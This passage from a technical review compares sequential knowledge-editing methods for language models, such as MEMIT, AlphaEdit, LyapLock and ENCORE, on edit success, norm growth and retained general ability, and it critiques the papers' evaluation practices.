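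Since W₀ minimises the cost when there are no new facts, the argument applies to every edit, including the first. Engineers call this recursive least squares. In the small example above, applying the two history-aware updates in sequence gives (0.26, −0.36), the same result as a single batch update with targets 1 and −0.6.

Plain MEMIT loses this property because it does not retain the keys from earlier edits. When the inverted matrix includes those keys, the penalty at each step accounts for all earlier edits.

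The result needs several conditions:

- The keys must stay fixed. With one edited layer this happens automatically, because the key enters W from below and an edit to W can't alter it. With several edited layers, changes lower down alter the keys higher up.
- The target values must stay fixed too. If each target comes from the current model, the stream still matches a batch with those same targets, but a batch on the unedited model would have used different ones.
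- λC and the weight on each fact can't change along the way.
- The residual has to be v − Wⱼk, measured from the current matrix. Using v − W₀k counts earlier progress twice. With λC = 1, k = 1 and W₀ = 0, writing a target of 1 over and over should give 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. With the wrong residual it gives 1/2, 5/6, 13/12 and keeps growing like log t.
- The arithmetic must be exact, or close to it.

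### Batch-equivalent editing over 10,000 edits

Liu and colleagues prove this equivalence for MEMIT's objective in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, and derive matching versions for EMMET and AlphaEdit. Their theorem writes the update with residuals from the unedited matrix, and subtracts what earlier edits have already contributed:

Δⱼ₊₁ = Δⱼ + (r − Δⱼk)kᵀAⱼ₊₁⁻¹, where r = v − W₀k and Δⱼ = Wⱼ − W₀

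Liu and colleagues describe history-aware editors as lacking the correction −Δⱼk. This is true only of an editor that measures r from W₀. AlphaEdit's published formula uses the current W, which already includes the correction. The actual difference between such an editor and their method is that Liu and colleagues compute every key and target on the unedited model.

In their experiments, they wrote 10,000 facts one at a time, with λ = 15,000 and no norm penalty. They edited five or six layers, depending on the model, and treated each layer as a separate problem. This keeps the keys fixed but differs from how MEMIT spreads an edit across layers. The table gives the results for MEMIT's objective on Qwen3-8B. An answer counted as correct only if it was the model's top prediction.

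| Facts written | CounterFact: edit success / paraphrase / neighbourhood | zsRE: same order | Norm of layer 4 (CounterFact) | Norm of layer 8 (CounterFact) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.8 / 54.4 / 11.3 | 94.8 / 89.1 / 38.2 | 170 | 191 |
| 5,000 | 95.7 / 51.6 / 9.9 | 93.4 / 86.7 / 37.8 | 193 | 202 |
| 10,000 | 91.3 / 49.0 / 8.8 | 90.9 / 84.5 / 37.2 | 212 | 214 |

The scores decline gradually, without collapsing. In theory, the norm can't exceed a fixed constant, but it was still rising at the end, though more slowly. Layer 4's norm grew by 7 between 1,000 and 2,000 facts, and by 3 over the last 1,000. The constant may be very large, because its denominator includes the smallest amount by which the keys cover any direction, and 10,000 edited keys can't span all 14,336 directions in Llama-3-8B.

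Rounding errors substantially reduced edit success. The fastest implementation updates the inverse recursively from one fact to the next, and its success fell to 81.2% after 10,000 CounterFact edits, compared with 91.3% for a true batch. Recomputing the inverse each time gave 88.2%, and only rebuilding the weights from W₀ at every step fully matched the batch. The speed the paper highlights, about 9 hours for 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B compared with 16 for MEMIT, is for the recursive version, so users can't get both that speed and the best scores.

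The method still worked when Liu and colleagues applied it to MEMIT's actual multi-layer procedure, which breaks the method's conditions because edits to lower layers change the keys in higher layers. On CounterFact, edit success was 92.1% for a true batch, 89.7% for the sequential version with targets from the unedited model, and 93.8% for the sequential version with targets from the current model. On zsRE, the corresponding figures were 91.3%, 88.8% and 98.3%.

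The last figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that feedback between the matrix and its target values causes collapse. At least on Qwen3-8B, fresh targets alone don't cause it. Rounding errors, or residuals measured from the wrong matrix, may partly explain why other history-aware editors fail.

### BetaEdit's correction to AlphaEdit

BetaEdit keeps AlphaEdit's projection but stops relying on it completely. It puts the preservation term back inside the projected space:

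ΔP = (V − WK)KᵀP(10I + (KKᵀ + λK₀K₀ᵀ + KₚKₚᵀ)P)⁻¹

Changes to directions just below the cut-off are now penalised more than changes to directions that ordinary text never uses. With P = I, the formula would be MEMIT with a history term and a norm penalty of 10.

The second change is to build P from λK₀K₀ᵀ + KₚKₚᵀ, so that new updates also avoid the directions of earlier edits. Recomputing P is slow, and BetaEdit does it only once every 1,000 edits.

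On Llama-3-8B, Liu and colleagues measured 89.0% edit success after 5,000 single CounterFact edits with both changes, and zero with either one missing. On GPT-J, all three versions scored within a point of one another. The next table compares methods after 10,000 single CounterFact edits, again counting only top predictions.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | GPT-J | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT with history term | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 27.2 / 15.5 / 2.3 | Liu and colleagues (BetaEdit) |
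| AlphaEdit | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 82.6 / 40.3 / 3.9 | Liu and colleagues (BetaEdit) |
| BetaEdit | 73.2 / 57.4 / 10.2 | 86.0 / 41.8 / 4.1 | Liu and colleagues (BetaEdit) |
| AlphaEdit, batch-equivalent | 92.5 / 71.4 / 20.8 | 95.6 / 61.5 / 11.9 | Liu and colleagues (*Rethinking*) |

The batch-equivalent version of AlphaEdit does better on every score, and on Llama-3-8B its neighbourhood score is close to the unedited model's 21.8. The two papers share lead researchers, models and batch size, but they handle the layers differently, so the comparison is imperfect. On zsRE, AlphaEdit again failed on Llama-3-8B without the correction. After 10,000 edits, its edit success was zero, compared with 96.6% for BetaEdit and 93.2% for history-aware MEMIT, which uses no projection.

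BetaEdit may also run out of directions for new edits. Each refresh can remove up to 1,000 directions from a space that has at most 14,336 in Llama-3-8B. This would be consistent with the drop in edit success from 89.0% to 73.2% between 5,000 and 10,000 facts.

All history terms depend on different facts having different keys. Liu and colleagues tried placing edits at the last token of the prompt, which is often a common word such as "is". Even with the history term, edit success on Llama-3-8B was only 54.7% after 300 edits and zero by 2,000. Several facts about one subject can also share a key. The key for "Malaysia" is the same whether the fact concerns its capital or its language, so least squares can only produce a compromise between the two targets.

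### LyapLock's budget for preservation error

LyapLock is designed to minimise the editing error while keeping the long-run average of a preservation loss below a limit D. The loss, ‖WK₀ − V₀‖², compares the current outputs on sampled keys with the original ones, so it measures the total drift.

With the paper's settings, the method's running tally (its "virtual queue") reduces to a weight w on the preservation loss, which starts at 1 and changes after each update:

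w ← max(w + loss/D − 1, 1)

If the loss is 50% over budget, w rises from 1 to 1.5, and then to 2 if the next update is equally far over. When the loss is under budget, w falls, but never below 1. *LyapLock* proves that the average loss stays within D if the tally grows more slowly than the number of updates.

At each update, LyapLock minimises the error on all facts written so far plus w times the preservation loss. It measures these against the stored targets and the original outputs, respectively, so each update also repairs some of the error that earlier ones left. If w never changed, this would be batch-equivalent editing for the keys and targets recorded along the way. The budget allows the balance to shift towards old knowledge as facts accumulate. But it doesn't add capacity, so if D stays fixed while the number of facts keeps growing, the edits must eventually get weaker.

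These are the paper's own results after 10,000 facts in batches of 100, under the standard scoring rules for each dataset:

| Model | CounterFact, AlphaEdit | CounterFact, LyapLock | zsRE, AlphaEdit | zsRE, LyapLock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 72.6 / 62.0 / 53.0 | 94.6 / 81.7 / 69.0 | 91.8 / 87.2 / 30.4 | 94.3 / 90.2 / 30.7 |
| GPT-J | 89.9 / 75.4 / 58.8 | 99.0 / 88.8 / 68.2 | 93.1 / 85.1 / 22.9 | 98.8 / 93.8 / 25.5 |
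| GPT-2 XL | 92.4 / 76.8 / 56.9 | 94.8 / 80.5 / 60.7 | 55.3 / 46.9 / 14.6 | 85.0 / 74.5 / 22.6 |

LyapLock performed much worse in the *Norm Anchors* experiments, where Liu and colleagues measured 62.6% edit success after 32,541 single edits from WikiBigEdit. The dataset was different and there were over 300 times as many updates, but the way LyapLock sets its budget may be a large part of the cause. The budget, D, is 60 times the preservation loss after the first update, which wrote 100 facts in LyapLock's own tests but writes only one when facts are edited one at a time. If the disturbances from different facts are roughly unrelated, the loss after one fact is about a hundredth as large. Keeping the multiplier at 60 would then shrink the budget by the same factor, while the number of facts tripled.

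A budget that tight should weaken the edits but leave the model working, and 62.6% is at least compatible with that. LyapLock's own tests also support this explanation. On Llama-3-8B with CounterFact, lowering the multiplier from 100 to 20 reduced edit success from 96.8% to 84.6% and raised the neighbourhood score from 67.4 to 72.5. Rerunning the long stream with a multiplier of about 6,000 would show whether this explanation is right.

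### Is a separate norm penalty still needed?

ENCORE's penalty, which Gupta and colleagues added to MEMIT, applies to each update but doesn't limit the total change. Combined with a history term, however, the penalties on individual updates become, in effect, a single penalty on the cumulative change. The argument for batch equivalence still holds when the total cost includes λₙ‖W − W₀‖², and each step then carries the penalty λₙ‖Δ‖². The cumulative penalty doesn't erase earlier facts, because their errors are still part of the cost.

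The batch-equivalent version of MEMIT made 10,000 edits without the extra penalty, and its norms grew only modestly, so the preservation and history terms can be enough when the keys and targets stay fixed. AlphaEdit does need its size term, but that is because the matrix inverse in its update wouldn't exist without it.

A norm penalty also doesn't keep a history-aware editor working if the editor's conditions fail. BetaEdit without its refreshed projector still had a history term, a preservation term and a size term with weight 10, but it scored zero on Llama-3-8B after 5,000 CounterFact edits. AlphaEdit also has history and size terms, but on the same model it lasted through the full stream of single CounterFact edits only with anchored target values. This result supports Liu and colleagues' argument that penalties on individual updates can leave the feedback between weights and values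 in place.

A penalty on the weight change therefore seems largely redundant when the editing method already accounts for past keys, but a limit on the target values can still matter when those values come from a model that earlier edits have changed. The direct test would be to add ENCORE's penalty to history-aware MEMIT and change nothing else, but none of these papers does this.

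## General ability retained, compared with MEMIT

Edit scores are only indirect evidence of whether a model can still do other tasks. Four papers tested models on unrelated tasks as the edits accumulated. They drew on the same six tests: SST-2 (the sentiment of film reviews), MRPC (whether two sentences mean the same thing), RTE and NLI (whether one sentence follows from another), CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects).

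The table summarises the main results. The ENCORE paper (Gupta and colleagues) and *Norm Anchors* (Liu and colleagues) plot their scores as curves without listing the values, so those rows describe the outcome in words.

| Source | Model | Facts written | Facts per update | Tests | MEMIT | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues (ENCORE) | Llama-2-7B | 10,000 | 100 | Six tasks, accuracy | Declined | Norm penalty held up, with or without early stopping; early stopping alone delayed the loss |
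| Gupta and colleagues (ENCORE) | Llama-3-8B | 10,000 | 100 | Six tasks, accuracy | Declined | Held up only with both remedies |
| Liu and colleagues (*Norm Anchors*) | Llama-3-8B | 20,877 | 1 | Six tasks, F1 | Near zero within about 4,000 | PRUNE, RECT and AlphaEdit also near zero within about 4,000; anchored AlphaEdit still worked at the end |
| Liu and colleagues (*Rethinking*) | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 10,000 | 1 | SST-2, accuracy | Large loss within a few hundred | AlphaEdit fell sharply after about 2,000; single-batch editing held up |
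| Liu and colleagues (*Rethinking*) | Qwen3-8B | 10,000 | 1 | SST-2, MMLU, CoLA, NLI, accuracy | – | Batch-equivalent MEMIT averaged 77.6 after 1,000 facts and 76.1 after 10,000 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 10,000 | 100 | Six tasks | Near zero after 3,000 | RECT near zero after 3,000, AlphaEdit after 8,000; editors with REVIVE kept 86% on average |

### Which remedy helped on which model

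In the ENCORE experiments, Gupta and colleagues tested each model after every 1,000 facts. On Llama-2-7B, early stopping delayed the decline in general ability, the norm penalty delayed it for much longer, and the two together did about as well as the penalty alone. Llama-3-8B kept its general ability to the end only when both methods were used.

The edit scores barely reflected this difference in general ability. On Llama-3-8B, adding early stopping to the penalty raised the overall CounterFact score by less than two points. Generation entropy was a better indicator because it rose sharply. A model can evidently rank the new object above the old one on most prompts even after losing much of its general ability.

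The comparison of components does not fully separate the effects of the penalty and early stopping, because the early-stopping setting changed when the penalty was added. On Llama-3-8B, the search for a target value ran for two extra steps with early stopping alone, but only one with the penalty as well, so some of the combination's advantage may come from stopping sooner. On Llama-2-7B, the number of extra steps rose from one to two, which could hide a benefit of early stopping.

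The same remedies had different effects with other editors. Early stopping clearly helped models edited with AlphaEdit keep their general ability. With EMMET, it made no difference to general ability, though it raised edit scores on both Llama models. The norm penalty didn't help preserve general ability with EMMET either, and at λₙ = 20 it made Llama-2-7B's slightly worse. So the evidence that a norm penalty preserves general ability comes from one editor, MEMIT, on two Llama models.

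Gupta and colleagues also ran these tests on GPT-2 XL, but older models are poorly suited to them because a model that starts close to chance has little measurable ability to lose. Zhang and colleagues left GPT-2 XL and GPT-J out of one of their GLUE analyses because both models score poorly before any editing.

### Single edits over a longer stream

In *Norm Anchors*, Liu and colleagues wrote the full CounterFact stream into Llama-3-8B one fact at a time. MEMIT, PRUNE, RECT and AlphaEdit all dropped to near-zero F1 within the first few thousand edits, typically by 4,000. AlphaEdit with anchored target values kept usable scores through all 20,877 edits. Most tasks stayed stable under anchoring, but MRPC declined noticeably. The ordering was the same on Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-J.

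Liu and colleagues describe this as extending the useful life of the model at least fivefold (20,877 divided by about 4,000). The comparison is fair against plain AlphaEdit, but against MEMIT it overstates the effect of anchoring, because AlphaEdit also adds a projection and protection of earlier edits.

A separate test isolates the effect of anchoring better. Liu and colleagues compared the general ability of each of the four editors, at the point where its edit scores had collapsed, with that of its anchored version after the same number of edits. The anchored versions did better on most tasks, with the smallest gap on RTE. But for MEMIT, this comparison was made after only 400 edits. Anchored MEMIT's edit scores collapsed at 1,500, so we can't assume it keeps general ability for nearly as long as anchored AlphaEdit.

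The curves also leave out ENCORE and LyapLock. Liu and colleagues compared those methods with anchoring on edit scores but not on general ability, so there is no direct comparison of a norm penalty and a fixed target length on general ability, which both are supposed to help retain.

### Filtering the update or remembering earlier edits

Zhang and colleagues compared editors with and without the protection of REVIVE. GLUE performance was close to zero after MEMIT edited 3,000 facts, while editors with REVIVE retained an average of 86% of the original performance after 10,000.

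The percentage of its original score that a model retains somewhat understates its loss of ability, because the score includes points it could get by guessing. Suppose a model starts with 80% accuracy on a task with two possible answers. If it keeps 86% of that score, its accuracy falls to 69%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model has kept only 19 of the 30 points that reflected real ability, or about 63%. REVIVE still prevents collapse, but a model that retains 86% of its score may have lost more than one seventh of its ability.

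In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu and colleagues found less benefit from methods that modify an update after the editor has computed it. They applied RECT, PRUNE, SPHERE and AdaEdit (which discards components with small singular values) to a version of AlphaEdit without protection for earlier edits. All four delayed the collapse by only a few hundred edits. This seems to contradict the REVIVE results, which came from a filter very similar to SPHERE's. Batch size could explain much of the difference, because Zhang and colleagues edited 10,000 facts in only 100 updates.

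Liu and colleagues found a consistent order among editors in how long Llama-3-8B-Instruct kept its SST-2 accuracy. With editors that don't account for earlier edits, the model lost much of that accuracy within a few hundred single edits. With editors that store earlier keys, it could keep its accuracy through thousands of edits, and with the batch-equivalent versions it did so through all 10,000.

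### What 100 questions per task can show

Gupta and colleagues used 100 questions for each task, balanced across the possible answers. For a model with true accuracy p, the standard error of a score on n questions is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

With 100 questions per task, the standard error at 50% accuracy is 5 points, so the 95% interval is about ±10 points. At 80% accuracy, the interval is about ±8 points. Averaging six tasks brings the total to 600 questions, which narrows the interval to about ±4 points near 50% accuracy.

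Tests before and after editing use the same questions, which makes the comparison more precise. The random variation in the score then depends on how many answers change. If editing changed 10 answers out of 100, each equally likely to become right or wrong, the score would typically stay within about 6 points of where it started. If it changed 60 out of 600, the score would typically stay within about 2.5 points.

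The sample is big enough to separate a working model from a broken one, because a collapse to chance is far larger than any of these margins. It is too small to rank methods that both work, or to establish that ENCORE causes no loss at all. Gupta and colleagues write "without noticeable loss" in their conclusion, which is about as strong a claim as the test supports.

Qwen3-8B's scores show how noisy such tests can be. During the zsRE edits, its MMLU accuracy was 73.5% after 1,000 facts, 75.0% after 9,000 and 70.5% after 10,000. The 4.5-point drop over the last 1,000 edits could be real, but scores on the other three tests hardly moved. If each test had 200 questions, as the half-point steps suggest, an MMLU score near 72% would have a margin of error of about ±6 points.

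### Accuracy and F1

The four papers don't all measure the same quantity. Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. F1 combines the share of the model's uses of a chosen label that are right with the share of that label's true cases that the model finds.

Accuracy and F1 differ greatly when a model gives the same answer to every question. On a balanced test with two labels, such a model has 50% accuracy. Its F1 is 67% for the label it always gives and zero for the other, which averages to 33%. On MMLU, which has four options, answering "A" every time gives 25% accuracy but an average F1 of 10%.

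A fall to near-zero F1 can therefore look more dramatic than the same failure measured by accuracy. F1 can also make a failure look milder. For CoLA, Liu and colleagues compute F1 on the acceptability label, so a broken model that called every sentence acceptable would score at least 67% on a test where half or more of the sentences are acceptable. A moderate F1 on CoLA is therefore weak evidence of retained ability, although the anchored model's scores on the other tasks make this explanation unlikely for its overall result.

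The useful comparison is between methods on the same graph. The difference between an F1 score from *Norm Anchors* and an accuracy from the ENCORE paper is not meaningful because they are different metrics.

The scores also depend on the prompts. Gupta and colleagues put worked examples in each prompt to raise the models' initial scores. The examples also show a damaged model what form its answer should take. Without them, a model may score zero because it no longer replies with one of the options, even if it could still identify the right one.

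### Batch size changes when MEMIT fails

The number of facts at which a method collapses is hard to interpret without the number of updates. Llama-3-8B had lost nearly all its general ability after MEMIT edited 3,000 facts in batches of 100, which is 30 updates. When MEMIT edited one fact per update, the model lost much of its SST-2 accuracy within a few hundred edits. With AlphaEdit, the model kept its general ability through 8,000 facts in batches of 100, or 80 updates, but that ability fell sharply after roughly 2,000 to 4,000 single edits.

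Larger batches do less damage per fact but more per update. This makes sense because a larger batch solves for more facts together but requires a bigger change each time. Neither the number of facts nor the number of updates can be used to compare all the papers.

ENCORE edited 10,000 facts in 100 updates, whereas the anchored model withstood 20,877 updates. But these two experiments don't show which method would preserve more ability under the same conditions.

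Batch size also affects how much a remedy appears to help. Almost any protection appears unnecessary if the experiment stops before MEMIT collapses, while a test run far past the collapse shows a very large gain for almost any protection that keeps the model working. The PRUNE paper's test after 100 single edits was an early example of such a gain, because MEMIT had already collapsed by then and PRUNE had not.

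### Who chose the settings

Gupta and colleagues tuned ENCORE separately for each model and dataset, and chose EMMET's penalties after looking at the results. Choosing settings this way is reasonable when exploring how a penalty behaves, but it tends to overstate how well they would work on new facts or other tasks.

In *Norm Anchors*, Liu and colleagues ran the competing methods with their developers' recommended settings. This avoids deliberately weak baselines, but the settings come from different conditions. MEMIT's preservation weight suits thousands of facts in one batch, and AlphaEdit's original tests used batches of 100. Neither setting necessarily suits single edits. The GEDIT experiments showed how much the weight can matter, so some of the baselines' early failures may be partly due to poor tuning.

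Anchoring is easy to set because its target length comes from measurements on the unedited model. REVIVE is nearly as easy, because Zhang and colleagues used the same threshold, 10% of the summed singular values, for every model and editor. They chose it after comparing several values on CounterFact and zsRE, the same datasets they report results on, but a single shared threshold is less likely to overfit those datasets than a separate one for each pairing of model and editor.

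A better comparison would test the same number of settings for every method, choose the best settings on one set of facts and tasks, and report results on another. It would also tune MEMIT's preservation weight, which is the obvious alternative to adding a new penalty.

### Gains that hold across the studies

Despite these problems, all four papers show that Llama-3-8B models lose much of their general ability over repeated MEMIT updates. The losses are too large to be sampling error, and they appear whether ability is measured by F1 or accuracy and whether each update edits one fact or 100. Plain AlphaEdit does not remove the problem in any of the papers, though they differ on how long it preserves general ability. RECT does badly in all three papers that include it.

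It's harder to say which protection is best. ENCORE, anchored AlphaEdit, REVIVE and batch-equivalent editing each kept a model working for at least 10,000 facts, but the evidence on general ability comes from each method's own designers. Still, the four groups limited the damage in very different ways, by changing the penalty, the target length, the directions of the update or the memory of earlier edits, so collapse is probably avoidable at this scale.

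The evidence that a norm penalty protects general ability is much narrower, coming from one paper's curves for two models, with 600 questions at each checkpoint. I have a fair amount of trust in the large improvement over plain MEMIT, but very little in small differences between ENCORE and its components.

### Running time

Most of the methods that protect general ability add little time to editing, and some reduce it. The table gives seconds per fact on Llama-3-8B, next to each paper's own timing for MEMIT. The figures from *Rethinking* are converted from total hours for 10,000 single edits.

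| Method | GPU | MEMIT | Method | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENCORE | A6000 | 8.71 | 3.35 | Gupta and colleagues |
| MEMIT with anchoring | H100 | 5.20 | 5.20 | Liu and colleagues (*Norm Anchors*) |
| MEMIT with REVIVE | A800 | 8.1 | 8.3 | Zhang and colleagues |
| AlphaEdit | A6000 | 5.8 | 6.5 | Liu and colleagues (*Rethinking*) |
| PRUNE | A6000 | 5.8 | 10.1 | Liu and colleagues (*Rethinking*) |
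| Batch-equivalent MEMIT, recursive version | A6000 | 5.8 | 3.2 | Liu and colleagues (*Rethinking*) |

ENCORE's saving comes from early stopping, and it is smaller on other models, at 31% on Llama-2-7B and 37% on GPT-2 XL.

The batch-equivalent method saves time through its recursive version, which avoids most matrix inversions. For single edits on Llama-3-8B, inverting the matrices for five layers takes about 3 seconds per fact. Over 10,000 facts, this adds between 8 and 10 hours to the roughly 8 hours needed to compute keys and target values. In batches of 100, an ordinary editor needs only 100 rounds of inversion, which take about five minutes, so the recursive version saves almost no time. Early stopping still helps with batches because every fact needs its own target.

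### All facts in one batch

In the Qwen3-8B experiment, the edit scores match those of a true batch. The general-ability scores that Liu and colleagues report should therefore also apply to plain MEMIT, where a single update writes the same facts using MEMIT's objective and each layer is solved separately.

On CounterFact, average accuracy over the four tasks was 77.6% after 1,000 facts and 76.1% after 10,000. NLI fell the most, from 83.5% to 80.5%, while CoLA rose by half a point. On zsRE, the average fell from 78.0% to 77.3%. Changes of this size could easily be noise. The scores leave out any loss caused by the first 1,000 facts, but they show no sign of an approaching collapse. SST-2 accuracy also held up on Llama-3-8B-Instruct after a batch of 10,000 facts.

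None of these batches used a norm penalty, so adding one could have recovered very little on these tests. A penalty should also help less with a single batch, which largely avoids the outdated keys, lengthened target values and unpenalised drift that come with repeated updates.

Edit success already falls as the batch grows, and a penalty that shrinks the update would probably reduce it further. The penalty might still be worthwhile for a much larger batch, or for a model such as Llama-2-7B, which tolerated only small batches when MEMIT edited a single layer. Otherwise, when all the facts are available at the start, writing them together is a simpler way to keep general ability than writing them in sequence and regularising each step.

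## Where the protection runs out

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from the researchers who designed them. Suresh and Hariharan, two independent researchers, published a replication of AlphaEdit in June 2026. They ran the released code on eight models and extended the stream of edits to 10,000 facts on four of them.

### Replicating AlphaEdit on old and new models

The replication succeeded on the three models from the original paper. After 2,000 edits in batches of 100, all 18 CounterFact and zsRE scores were within about two points of the published ones. The next table shows the five models that the original paper did not cover. Each cell gives edit success, paraphrase score and neighbourhood score.

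| Model | CounterFact, unedited | CounterFact, 2,000 edits | zsRE, unedited | zsRE, 2,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.3 / 17.0 / 85.1 | 91.7 / 87.0 / 60.0 | 29.9 / 29.2 / 26.4 | 88.0 / 82.4 / 24.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.2 / 13.6 / 87.1 | 97.5 / 90.9 / 66.5 | 32.7 / 31.6 / 28.2 | 92.9 / 87.2 / 29.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.7 / 18.8 / 84.0 | 99.8 / 88.8 / 80.0 | 40.9 / 38.7 / 37.2 | 96.8 / 90.0 / 46.3 |
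| Gemma-2-2B | 12.8 / 16.6 / 86.1 | 45.3 / 48.2 / 55.2 | 10.9 / 10.2 / 12.4 | 0.4 / 0.3 / 0.5 |
| Phi-3 (3.8B) | 46.4 / 45.0 / 54.5 | 48.9 / 50.0 / 49.7 | 2.2 / 2.2 / 3.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 |

AlphaEdit worked on the Llama and Qwen models and failed on the other two. Suresh and Hariharan attribute the Gemma-2 failure to an extra normalisation step. In most models, the output of W goes straight into the residual stream, so an editor can calculate what a change to W will add there. Gemma-2 normalises that output first. Suppose W returns (3, 4) and an edit adds (5, 0). Ignoring the learned scale factors, the normalised output goes from (0.85, 1.13) to (1.26, 0.63), so the stream changes by about (0.42, −0.50) instead of the intended (5, 0).

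This explanation is convincing, although they didn't confirm it by adapting the editor. The extra normalisation would also make Gemma-2 a good test of the norm-growth argument. If the editor accounted for it, the edited matrix could grow without increasing the norm of the vector the layer adds to the residual stream.

Their explanation for Phi-3 is weaker. They suggest that the edit is misdirected because Phi-3 stores several matrices fused together, including the two in the first half of its MLP block. But AlphaEdit changes the matrix in the second half, and fusing matrices changes how they are stored, not what the model computes. The unedited Phi-3 also gave "Paris" and "Berlin" nearly equal probabilities, which is further evidence of a mismatch between the model and the test code.

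### From 2,000 edits to 10,000

Suresh and Hariharan tested general ability after every 1,000 edits. Llama-3-8B had the best starting scores of the four models on most tasks, and its scores fell the most. Several declined steadily after about 5,000 to 7,000 edits, and its F1 on MMLU fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits, which is no better than always choosing the same letter.

On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, Llama-3-8B's F1 fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1, with the sharp drop after about 5,000 edits. Llama-3.2-3B collapsed within the first few thousand edits. GPT-J held up well, and GPT-2 XL dropped early but recovered.

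They also used XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests that a model should refuse with harmless ones that only sound unsafe. Llama-3-8B kept its score for about 5,000 edits, then fell sharply to the level of the other three models. Because all four models ended up with similar scores, Suresh and Hariharan suggest that refusals may be less sensitive to editing than knowledge is. But models that treated every request the same way would also score similarly. A single score can't show whether the edited Llama-3-8B was answering dangerous requests or refusing harmless ones.

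The CounterFact scores from the longer streams are harder to believe:

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97.5 / 90.9 / 66.5 | 48.2 / 47.5 / 46.7 | 47.5 / 47.1 / 44.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 99.3 / 93.4 / 69.0 | 49.0 / 49.7 / 49.5 | 69.4 / 60.8 / 52.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 / 94.6 / 66.1 | 49.2 / 49.1 / 51.3 | 48.5 / 48.7 / 51.8 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 / 96.1 / 75.7 | 48.3 / 48.9 / 51.4 | 97.8 / 89.7 / 62.2 |

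After 10,000 edits, GPT-J failed on only about 217 facts. Even if all of those were among the first 5,000 edited, the model got about 96% of the first 5,000 right, compared with 48% after only 5,000 edits. AlphaEdit doesn't rewrite old facts, so it is hard to see how another 5,000 unrelated edits could have restored the facts it had failed on.

The scores at 5,000 edits are probably the faulty ones. *LyapLock* reports that AlphaEdit's edit success on Llama-3-8B was still 97.3% after 5,000 facts, although its result at 10,000 roughly agrees with Suresh and Hariharan's. On GPT-2 XL, the two papers disagree at 10,000 as well, with 92.4% in *LyapLock* and 48.5% in Suresh and Hariharan. Suresh and Hariharan interpret the shared drop at 5,000 as a possible structural limit, reached when the free directions run out, but acknowledge that GPT-J's recovery may be an artefact. The MMLU losses are more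 credible because they developed over several checkpoints and are consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that Llama-3-8B had almost no general ability left after 8,000 AlphaEdit edits.

The replication is also weak evidence about how AlphaEdit compares with MEMIT, because Suresh and Hariharan overlooked MEMIT's preservation term and ran no MEMIT baseline of their own.

### Good edit scores and incoherent text

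A bug in the released code partly explains why the edited models produced incoherent text despite their good edit scores. The code generates text for several prompts at once and sets up the context from the length of the shortest prompt, which can misalign the longer ones. When Suresh and Hariharan switched to a standard generation function and ran the prompts one by one, the unedited models' text seemed to become coherent, but the edited models' text did not.

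Results from *Norm Anchors* suggest that editing needn't have this effect. Both papers report the consistency score, which measures how closely generated text resembles a Wikipedia passage about the object. Both give 3.55 for the unedited Llama-3-8B, which is suspiciously low. But Liu and colleagues measured 31.9 after 20,877 edits with anchored AlphaEdit, which would be surprising if the text were incoherent. It is unresolved whether plain AlphaEdit damages generation after 2,000 edits or the code has a second fault.

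### Why standard tests flatter editors

A model can pass the standard tests without producing the new fact. CounterFact's two-way comparison checks only whether the new answer is more probable than the old one. An edit therefore counts as a success if the model gives the new answer, "Singapore", a probability of 0.2%, the old answer, "Kuala Lumpur", 0.1%, and "located" 40%, even though the model would not output "Singapore".

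Tests on zsRE usually rely on teacher forcing, which means supplying the correct earlier tokens of the answer while testing each later one. Suppose an answer has four tokens, and the model gets each one right 90% of the time when given the correct tokens before it. Its average score per token is 90%, but when it writes the answer by itself, it gets all four right only 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of the time. The test also stops after the fourth token, so it doesn't count any errors the model would have made after that.

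In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much these conditions matter. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets, and edited each model only on questions it had got wrong. Every edit started from the unedited model, so damage from earlier edits could not accumulate. The table shows average scores for 3,000 of these questions on Llama-3-8B. Each row keeps the changes in the rows above it and adds one more.

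| Test conditions | ROME (corrected version) | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone, teacher forcing, share of tokens that match | 98.5 | 96.5 |
| Task instructions added before the question | 93.0 | 90.7 |
| The model continues from its own tokens | 85.1 | 78.6 |
| A second language model judges the whole answer | 78.3 | 70.4 |
| The model writes until it produces a stop token | 55.6 | 52.9 |

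The last change causes the largest drop in performance. When their output was not cut off at the right length, edited models often repeated the answer or added something false. One model correctly answered "April 1st" to a question about April Fools' Day and then continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". Some of this drop may not come from editing, because a base model such as Llama-3-8B has had little training in when to stop.

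With all these changes, six editors averaged 38.5% on QAEdit with Llama-2-7B-chat, compared with about 96% under the usual tests. The locate-and-edit methods MEMIT and ROME scored above that average, at 55.2% and 58.5%. GRACE and WISE, which store edits in added modules, lowered it with scores of 1.2% and 21.6%.

The gap became much wider over a sequence of edits. After Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to write 1,000 QAEdit facts one at a time, none of the three models got more than 0.2% of them right. MEMIT did best when it wrote all 1,000 in one batch, but still scored below 30%. A single batch avoids most of the damage from sequential editing, but it evidently doesn't guarantee that the model can state the new facts.

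### AlphaEdit when the model writes freely

Yang and colleagues did not test a regularised editor. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EtCon*, tested AlphaEdit under similar conditions. They wrote 1,000 facts one at a time, asked the edited model to reason step by step before answering, and had GPT-4.1 judge the answers. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where the third score is for unrelated questions:

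| Dataset | Unedited | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | EtCon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
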